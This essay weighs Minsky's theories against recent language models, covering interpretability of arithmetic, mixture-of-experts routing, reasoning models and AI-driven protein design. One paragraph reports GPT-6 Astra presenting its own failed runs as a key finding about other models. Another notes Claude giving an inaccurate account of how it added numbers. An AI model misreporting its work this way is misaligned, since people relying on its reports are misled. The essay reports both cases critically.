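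Minsky wrote in 2005 that statistical, genetic and logical learning schemes had all "tapered off". Large language models have not tapered off yet. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, above an earlier trend for reasoning models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, see fast progress in the skills needed for AI research and add that these skills are getting harder to measure.

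Minsky had also expected different tasks to interfere with each other more as a network grew. He was right about machines that have to keep learning, as a baby does, but wrong about machines that learn everything in one long session. Large networks cope well with thousands of tasks if the training data mixes them together, but a network that learns something new afterwards can lose what it learned before. In 2025, Sutton called this a known weakness of deep learning. He also said that nothing in the standard training procedure makes a network generalise well, and that people keep adjusting the system until it does.

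His prediction about reflection was partly right. He complained in 2008 that researchers were denying the limits of "non-recursive" networks, in which signals pass through only once. Engineers have since added loops. A language model that reasons in writing takes its own earlier words as input before producing the next ones. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", a term for networks that send a signal through some layers more than once.

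But nobody had to design how models reflect on their work. Patel described models that write out an approach, notice that it is wrong and start again with another. Silver and Sutton quote a report from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that a model given the right incentives developed advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. Minsky had thought designers would need to supply critics for this.

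In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do some of the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. One of Minsky's simplest critics, which detects when many attempts have failed in the same way, might have caught the mistake.

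Minsky was right that numerical links are "opaque to high-level reasoning", as he put it in 2008. Nobody can still read a large network's knowledge directly from its weights, although researchers have learned to recognise some of what forms inside. Sutton similarly complains that people have fed these models so much that they can only guess what information the models already had. But in 1990 Minsky had expected opacity to lead networks into dead ends, and instead they kept improving even though people could not follow what they had learned.

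### What the best models still do badly

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the original 240 projects, that would be a rise from 6 to about 99, with more than half still below a professional's standard.

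Epoch AI tests models against the standard it expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard on any of the tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

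These weaknesses resemble what Minsky would expect from a machine without good critics. A model that prefers its own poor work has no reason to try another approach. In Epoch's October test, Hong and colleagues had found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that need judgement. Given many examples and asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one with far too much information, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

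However, a list of current failures is weak evidence for a permanent limit. Minsky's 2008 list of things machines couldn't do included telling dogs from cats. Epoch has already dropped the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) comes closer to testing Minsky's main objection, that baby machines don't invent new methods. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, which people had invented, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. This fits Minsky's belief that people learn most by understanding their failures. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best results reached 15% of the improvement that the human technique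 gives.

That is a poor result, but the comparison favors humans, because the human technique worked well enough to publish and most ideas that human researchers try don't. Owen and Bye describe these as early results from a single target technique. A fairer test would give human researchers the same time and money and count how many came up with something as good.

### Is human writing a simple start?

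A language model begins with random weights and a simple rule for changing them, so in that sense it starts with less than any baby. But it receives an enormous amount of text. In his 2005 chapter, Minsky cited research by Thomas Landauer, who found that none of his subjects could learn faster than about two bits a second, whatever the material. At that rate, a person would learn about 4 billion bits in a lifetime. Minsky also cited an estimate that ordinary text carries about six bits of information per word. A trillion words would then hold as much as 1,500 people could learn in their lifetimes, and the largest models train on several trillion words.

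The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. Human writing includes proofs, repair manuals, legal arguments, lists of common mistakes, and advice to divide a hard problem into parts. A network that learns to continue such text learns something of each method these texts use. Minsky counted language and culture among the sources of human diversity, and language models draw on them too.

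AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, comes much closer to a real baby machine. It began with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and discovered new strategies that changed how people play. But these games are closed worlds with a precise score and no limit on practice. Silver and Sutton admit that systems of this kind never extended to open-ended problems, and that the field largely dropped them in favour of models trained on human data, which could do many more things.

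Human examples help so much because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from. If a learner begins with random attempts and only one in a trillion solves the problem, it will almost never receive a reward, so it can't tell which changes are improvements, like the hill-climber on Minsky's mesa. If it first imitates people and then succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will give it about ten successes. Human proofs were only about 0.1% of the proofs AlphaProof learned from, but without them it might have taken far longer to find any others.

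Whether human writing counts as a simple start depends on what Minsky was claiming. If he meant that engineers have to design many methods and put them into a machine, it does count, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the proofs and repair manuals as parts of a design. The success of language models is then strong evidence against him. If he meant that no simple learner will invent all these methods by itself, it doesn't count, because people had already invented them. Minsky conceded in 1990 that a long enough search could produce everything a brain does, and a language model starts from some of the results of such a search.

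A system that learns from human writing can also go beyond it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a machine can check a finished proof and learn from the result. No one has yet shown how much computation a learner would need to arrive at counting, writing and proof without help from people.

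## Does a single trained network contain many methods?

A language model learns arithmetic, grammar and medicine through the same training procedure, but it could use very different mechanisms for each. If one procedure regularly produces such variety, Minsky may have been right that a capable machine contains many methods, and Sutton may have been right that general learning can produce them without people designing each one.

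However, the variety Minsky wanted was several representations of the same problem, along with critics and selectors to switch methods when one failed. A network could have thousands of specialised parts without having either multiple representations or a way to switch methods.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of it from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their conclusions by changing features in the original model.

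Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer. The first path can be rough because any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same result.

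The feature for "6 plus 9" also works outside ordinary sums. It activates on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

The researchers also asked the model how it had added the numbers. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school, but they had found a different process inside it. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned this separately from how to add.

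The two paths represent the same number in different forms, one by its size and the other by its last digit, but neither can replace the other. The last digit alone leaves 18 possible answers for the sum of two two-digit numbers, and the estimate alone is usually a little off. The paths are therefore two parts of one method, unlike counting and matching, either of which is enough for a child to recognise three things.

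Lindsey and colleagues also found a case closer to what Minsky had in mind. When the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses two paths at once. One identifies the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, while the other goes more directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path did affect the answer.

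Some features work a little like selectors. Given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to the remaining step and lead the model to use the 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27. This selection is based on the type of problem, though, and the example shows no sign that anything detects a failed attempt.

It is hard to tell how common this is, because the tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes.

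### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found many more mechanisms for arithmetic in four other language models. They looked for the neurons that matter most when a model answers a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". In the later half of Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, about 200 neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to explain most of the model's performance on arithmetic.

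The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an input falls within a certain range. The researchers called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

A few such rules can narrow down an answer. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts those ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

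To test whether the rules produce the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In another test, switching off neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

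The model kept about two-thirds of its accuracy after losing a whole type of rule, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Minsky had explained human reliability in much the same way. But these rules all work the same way. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of some answers, and none checks the result.

Having more rules also didn't make the model more reliable. When the researchers compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

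The rules formed gradually. The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from different stages of its training. In the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, the same kind of mechanism already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues note that they chose the types of rule themselves, so a different set of categories might have revealed a different structure.

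### Adding by turning a dial

Some networks learn one compact method instead. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock. The networks had learned to treat each number as an angle and add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 is a turn of 240 degrees and 6 is a turn of 180. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

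A network can do this by multiplying and adding a few numbers, because

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and there is a similar formula for the sine. The networks first memorised the examples. The rotation mechanism grew more gradually, and later the memorising parts disappeared. For a while, then, the network had two methods for the same task, and further training removed one of them.

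Even here, researchers disagree about how many methods there are. Some networks combine the two numbers by averaging their positions on the circle. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, which is half of 14, and the rest of the network can recover the answer from that. Researchers called this the "pizza" method, as opposed to the "clock" method above, and found that one network can contain both. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of a single algorithm. On their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, and the correct answer is the one all the sets share.

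Newer work has also found rotations in full-sized language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) proposes that three mid-sized models add by a version of the clock method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places round it. It uses the same mechanism for days of the week, hours and ordinary sums.

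The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from its work on 6 + 8 into its work on an unrelated question about months. The model then answered "February". They also traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and switched off the rest of the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

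The 28 neurons form separate groups, each of which works out the sum on a circle of a different size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the research by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The answer is 0 on the circle of 2, and 4 on the circles of 5 and 10. Larger circles, of up to 100, distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The larger circles seem to be imprecise, so the small ones help to separate neighbouring numbers. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, the model became more likely to give an answer one too high or too low.

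This looks much like Claude's method for 36 + 59. A large circle gives the approximate size of the sum, and the circle of 10 gives its last digit. This also overlaps with the bag of heuristics, since a neuron that responds to even answers could count as a rule of thumb in one study and as part of a circle in the other. The studies examined different models, or different parts of them, so they may have found different mechanisms. But part of the disagreement is probably about how to describe the same kind of mechanism.

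The model does change the representation in the question about August, by turning a problem about months into one about numbers, solving it and converting the answer back to a month. But it can't always use these steps separately. Llama-3.1-8B answers 82% of the month questions correctly when the number of months is at most twelve, yet it can't do modular arithmetic with 12 when asked directly. For larger numbers, it often gets the sum right but gives the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues could recover the correct sum from inside the model in 63% of tests on such mistakes.

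### When does a network learn the exact method?

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out part of the answer for one task. A network sees a set of points, some of which have lines between them, and has to decide which points are connected by some route. An exact method exists, which follows the lines outward step by step. In the simplified network they analysed, each layer triples the distance the network can cover, so a network with $L$ layers can handle routes of up to

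$$3^L$$

steps. With two layers, that is nine steps.

There is also a shortcut, which is to guess that two points are connected if both have many lines. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer networks on random examples with 20 points. The networks got nearly everything right on new examples of the same kind, but they failed almost completely on two separate chains of ten points, although no route there is longer than nine steps.

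The researchers proved that the weights of their simplified network divide into a part that follows routes exactly and a part that uses the shortcut of counting lines. Both can be present at once. Training examples within the network's range strengthen the first part, and examples with longer routes strengthen the second, because the exact method can't solve them but the shortcut still helps. When Ye and colleagues removed the out-of-range examples, both the simplified and the ordinary networks learned the exact method.

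The variety of the data matters too. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer network to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of sources, and each source had its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network could memorise the sources and identify the one that produced the sequence, or it could count which symbols had followed which so far, a method that also works for new sources. Each method has a cruder version that uses only how common each symbol is.

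All four strategies appeared, each with its own circuit. With few sources the network ended up memorising, and with many it learned the general method. With numbers in between, it learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation, which gave better results on the sources it was trained on. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves a related result, that a network trained on another task avoids a shortcut based on position if its training data are varied enough.

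These are small networks doing artificial tasks, but they suggest what to expect from large ones. A language model has plenty of varied examples of ordinary addition, so a fairly exact method can form. For many other tasks, it will see problems too hard for any exact method it has room for, and shortcuts will help there. The result should be a mixture of exact methods and shortcuts, as in the examples from Claude and Llama. However, in these experiments the data determine which methods a network learns during training, whereas Minsky wanted a machine to choose among methods while working on a problem.

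### Do mixture-of-experts models have experts?

Many large language models are built with separate parts and a mechanism for choosing among them. In an ordinary model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the same large block of neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several smaller networks called experts and adds a router, which sends each token to a few of them.

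Mixtral, a model released by the French company Mistral in late 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. The router gives every expert a score $s_i$ based on the token's current representation $x$ and keeps the set $T$ of the two highest. The output is a weighted sum of what those two experts produce:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}\, E_i(x)$$

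If the two scores are 2 and 1, the first expert's output counts for 73% and the second's for 27%. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, and nobody assigns the experts their subjects.

The main reason for this design is to limit computation. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) explains that the design increases the total number of weights while keeping the computation for each token manageable. Mixtral uses only a quarter of its experts' weights on any one token.

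The experts are also much more alike than their name suggests. They have the same structure, take in and produce the same kinds of lists of numbers, and differ only in their weights. Logic and analogy, by contrast, differ in how they represent a problem and in what they do with it.

Mistral's researchers checked whether their model's experts specialized by subject and were surprised to find no obvious sign that they did. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts all used the experts in very similar proportions, and only a set of mathematics problems used them slightly differently. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on grammar than on subject.

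*RouterInterp* (2026) repeats this analysis on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and again finds that the experts show little preference for particular subjects. It proposes that each expert specializes in many narrow, unrelated kinds of text, and that these specialties cancel out when researchers sort documents by topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that handle much of the processing whatever the subject.

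Other results show more specialisation. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with 8,192 small experts. When the text is about finance instead of a river, 86% of the experts that process the word "bank" are different. The few that stay the same mostly deal with grammatical words. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks at the neurons inside experts. A typical expert serves several subjects, but experts with an unusually large share of the neurons for a subject also receive 4 to 26 percentage points more of its text.

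So the experts do specialise, but usually not by academic subject. The router is also a poor match for the critics in Minsky's theory, because it chooses experts before they have done anything and doesn't check whether their output is good.

### Arguments within written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing is a better place to look for critics, because it can look back at what it has done. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that such models reason well partly because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. The title echoes Minsky's *The Society of Mind*.

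They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several models that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the reasoning and counted four things:

- questions that the text goes on to answer
- shifts to a different approach or point of view
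- conflicts, such as "Wait, that can't be right"
- attempts to reconcile conflicting views

The researchers compared each reasoning model's text with that of an ordinary model built on the same base, adjusting for the problem and the length of the text. DeepSeek-R1's text was 35 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers, 21 points more likely to shift its point of view, and 19 points more likely to reconcile views. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46, 38 and 34 points, and its text was also 29 points more likely to express a conflict. Most of these features appeared more often in DeepSeek-R1's text when the problems were harder.

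Gemini also estimated how many voices each text contained and gave each voice a personality and a field of expertise. In a chemistry problem, it found five, including one that sceptically rechecked assumptions and another that recalled similar reactions. To test these judgements, the researchers had Gemini read 1,196 real debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers were closely correlated with the true numbers, and in debates with four speakers it assigned 69% of the words to the right person. But all the debates had between two and eight speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini would find only one voice in the notes of somebody working alone.

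To find out whether the conversational style affects accuracy, the researchers tested a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a feature in the model that becomes active at expressions of surprise in conversations, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also asked more questions, changed its approach more often and checked more of its results.

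This is a large effect, but suppressing the feature had a much smaller one. It made the reasoning less conversational and reduced accuracy only to 23.8%. If conversation were essential to the model's ordinary performance, we would expect a larger drop. Strengthening a random conversational feature also helped much less, raising accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature did. Surprise may be especially useful because it leads the model to reconsider, whether or not a second voice is involved.

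Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it questioned and disagreed with itself more often, though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. The model switched approaches increasingly often until about round 160, then less often as it learned to reach answers with fewer switches. It hardly became more likely to reconcile its approaches, so they seem to have competed rather than combined.

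In a related experiment, some models first learned from sample solutions written as dialogues, and others from solutions to the same problems written in one voice. After 40 rounds of further training, the first group solved about 38% of puzzles and the second 28%. With a different base model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 rounds. Both sets of sample solutions were correct, so this is the best evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. But the models had only about three billion weights, and the original small model eventually caught up with its dialogue-trained version without any sample dialogues.

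In an earlier study, *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe QwQ-32B very differently, as a monologue reasoner that tends either to reuse one strategy or to switch for no good reason. They put several problems into a single prompt, all from sets the model handled fairly well one problem at a time. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 74% with one problem to 27% with ten. Sometimes the model answered only the first problem, or tried to apply that problem's solution to the others.

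The model wrote only about 3% more for ten competition problems than for one, so each got roughly a tenth of the usual work. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the fall. Still, when the model writes "Wait" and tries something else, Kim and colleagues count this as a useful change of perspective, while Shu and colleagues often see a loss of concentration. Both studies agree that training a model to reason as a dialogue can help.

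The resemblance to Minsky's theory is mostly an analogy. Kim and colleagues mention him in one sentence and take their ideas mainly from research on human groups. Minsky's agents are mindless processes that don't understand each other, but the voices in the text all come from the same network and are more like complete people who share a language. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 also shows that what a model writes about its reasoning may not describe what happens inside it.

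But the written reasoning contains something that works like a critic. A model playing Countdown compares its result with the target, writes that they don't match, and goes back to try a different approach. This check affects what the model writes next. None of the studies of arithmetic inside a network found such a mechanism. When researchers disabled one kind of rule, the others kept working as before, and when they disabled the 28 addition neurons in Llama, no other part of the network compensated enough to keep its accuracy above 24%.

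A stricter test of Minsky's idea would disable a method that a model normally uses and check whether the model detects its mistakes, tries a different kind of method and solves the problem with it. Countdown would be an easy place to start, because the target makes every failure obvious. The test would be harder to pass in research or office work, where Epoch AI found that even the leading models of late 2026 tended to rely on their first attempts.

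## Do systems built from different parts beat one general model?

The networks in those studies developed their mechanisms during training, but engineers can also supply variety by joining parts that work differently. A hybrid system combines different kinds of method, such as a neural network and a symbolic proof checker. A modular system divides the work among parts that exchange limited information. Both are closer to what Minsky recommended than one large network is, but they should also do better than one model with the same resources.

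### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, has argued for hybrid systems since the 1990s. His basic complaint is that neural networks don't reliably learn rules that hold for every value of a variable. In one of his early examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. A person would see that the rule is "copy whatever you get", but the network's unit for the last digit was never trained to output a 1.

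Today's language models copy short numbers without trouble, and Marcus now points to longer tasks. In 2025 he cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study that included the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The reasoning models in the study solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones, although the rule for choosing moves stays the same. Critics replied that a model can write a few lines of code that print the moves for any number of disks.

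Marcus accepts that reply and says it supports his view. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that leading models had improved partly by calling a Python interpreter, which is a symbolic system, so the industry was already building hybrids. He has a point, but this claim is weaker than his earlier one. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) also called for a large store of built-in knowledge and explicit models of the world, and a network that has learned when to run a program needs neither.

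Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, wants separate modules but not symbolic ones. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes six parts, nearly all of them trainable. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what each action would lead to, a cost module scores the predicted states, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs. The sixth part, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task, which makes it the nearest thing in the design to Minsky's selectors. To plan, the machine looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ with the lowest total predicted cost:

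$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = W(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $W$ is the world model and $C$ is the cost. A robot that has to move a cup can try several pushes in $W$ before it touches anything.

LeCun also has an argument against models that write one token after another. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of $n$ tokens stays right with probability

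$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 1%, this is 37% for a hundred tokens and almost zero for a thousand. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrected 99% of them, the chance for a thousand tokens would be about 90%. Models that reason in writing correct some of their errors, so the argument is much weaker against them than it was against the models of 2022.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems around world models. The best evidence for the approach so far is V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of robot data. It could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were short and simple.

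### Finding proofs and checking them

Hybrids had their clearest early success in mathematics. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2024, joined a small language model to a symbolic engine that derives everything it can from a geometric diagram. Suppose the task is to show that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The engine may fail to prove this from the triangle alone. The language model then suggests adding the midpoint of the third side, and the engine proves the result by showing that the two smaller triangles are congruent.

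On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry's engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25. GPT-4 alone solved none, and the engine solved only 15 when GPT-4 suggested the extra points, so the gain came from a network trained for this job. Sinha and colleagues (2024) then tried Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s. It solved 15 of the problems, including two of the five AlphaGeometry missed, bringing the combined total to 27. A weaker method succeeded where a stronger one failed, as in the solver portfolios for logical formulas, and this is how Minsky thought variety should help.

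AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 Olympiad, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems as printed and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit.

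Within a year, a general model had overtaken the hybrid at finding proofs. But the hybrids kept improving. Harmonic, a company that trains models to write proofs in Lean, also reported a gold-medal result on the 2025 problems. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved major mathematical results, and some of these proofs have passed a check in Lean.

Checking answers is a different job from finding them, and the result depends more on the checker as problems get harder. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. With a perfect checker, it has a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 attempts. Now suppose the checker accepts every correct proof but also accepts 1% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about 100 correct proofs and 99 incorrect ones, so an accepted proof has only about a 50% chance of being correct.

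Lean is very good at this because a small core program, which people have examined closely, checks every proof. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone translating "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" leaves out the word "even", the number 11 is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof that the statement is false.

A network can also check proofs, though less reliably. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write solutions to the 2025 Olympiad problems, then look for errors in them and try again. Picking the best of 32 separate attempts had earned the model about 32% of the points, and this procedure raised its score to about 86%. Minsky's distinction between solving a problem and criticising the attempt was useful here, but the critic did not need to be a different kind of machine, since the same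 network did both jobs with different instructions.

### Protein design

Biologists often want a binder, a small protein that attaches to a particular target, for example to block a receptor. Designing one usually takes three steps, each done by a different specialized network. The first generates a three-dimensional shape that should fit the target, the second chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and the third predicts the chain's folded structure so that researchers can discard the least promising candidates.

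OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general models doing part of this work with reasoning and code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The article reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory bound (10.9%), including at least one for each target.

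The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, reported a success rate of 19%. OpenAI pointed out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen the designs and what they count as binding. Suppose, for example, that 50 designs in a pool of 1,000 would bind, and a filter keeps 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It passes 40 designs that would bind and 95 that wouldn't, which raises the success rate from 5% to about 30% without improving any design. The 10.9% therefore measures the whole chain of models, and comparing GPT-6.2's shapes with RFdiffusion's would require a test with the same targets and the same filter.

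The general models had a larger role in a second experiment. They rewrote the loops that six nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, use to bind their targets, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. They also redesigned parts of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, but the starting proteins already bound their targets.

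凤凰网科技 reports that an internal OpenAI model produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time on MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required piece of structure. RFdiffusion, a specialist model from 2023, did so 27.8% of the time, and GPT-6.2 came slightly below it. The general model that beat RFdiffusion may not have caught up with current specialists. 张 (2026), in *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质*, describes RFdiffusion3, which places individual atoms. It beat its predecessor, RFdiffusion2, on 37 of 41 enzyme designs and was about ten times as fast.

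In Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude models ran entire design campaigns using open-source specialist networks. Claude researched each target, decided where a binder should attach, installed the specialist programs, divided a computing budget among them and ranked 30 designs for each target. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. On the 15 targets with usable results, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, compared with 49% of the designs Claude ranked first.

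Ten different programs generated the shapes, which sounds like Minsky's advice to use multiple ways to do each thing. Shanehsazzadeh also reports how well different programs, alone and in combination, rank designs whose laboratory results are known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best single program scored 0.62 and a combination of three scored 0.66. The improvement is small, perhaps because all three are neural networks that do the same job.

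On one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open design competition. But Claude was not compared with an expert who had the same programs and money. Claude also had a reading list that included reports from earlier competitions.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude's achievement was directing specialist programs, not learning the physics of proteins. Much of the skill also came from people, who gave Claude about 16,000 words of instructions on which programs to consider, how to pace the budget and how to check results before reporting them. Minsky's 2004 design relied on a store of similar knowledge and a special architecture to use it, whereas Claude, a general model, read its instructions as ordinary prose.

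General and specialised models are also getting harder to tell apart. In August 2025, OpenAI was using a specialised network, GPT-4b micro, for protein engineering. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison, but could no longer predict the next amino acid when the sequence was shuffled. The GPT-6.2 models showed no sign of this ability. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained Claude on large numbers of protein sequences.

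If so, Claude has absorbed a specialist's data rather than substituted reasoning for the specialist's knowledge. Ouyang makes a similar argument about predicting protein shapes in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. This gives reason to doubt that reasoning alone accounts for the results, but it doesn't support the view that proteins require a separate kind of machine, since one network learned both proteins and English.

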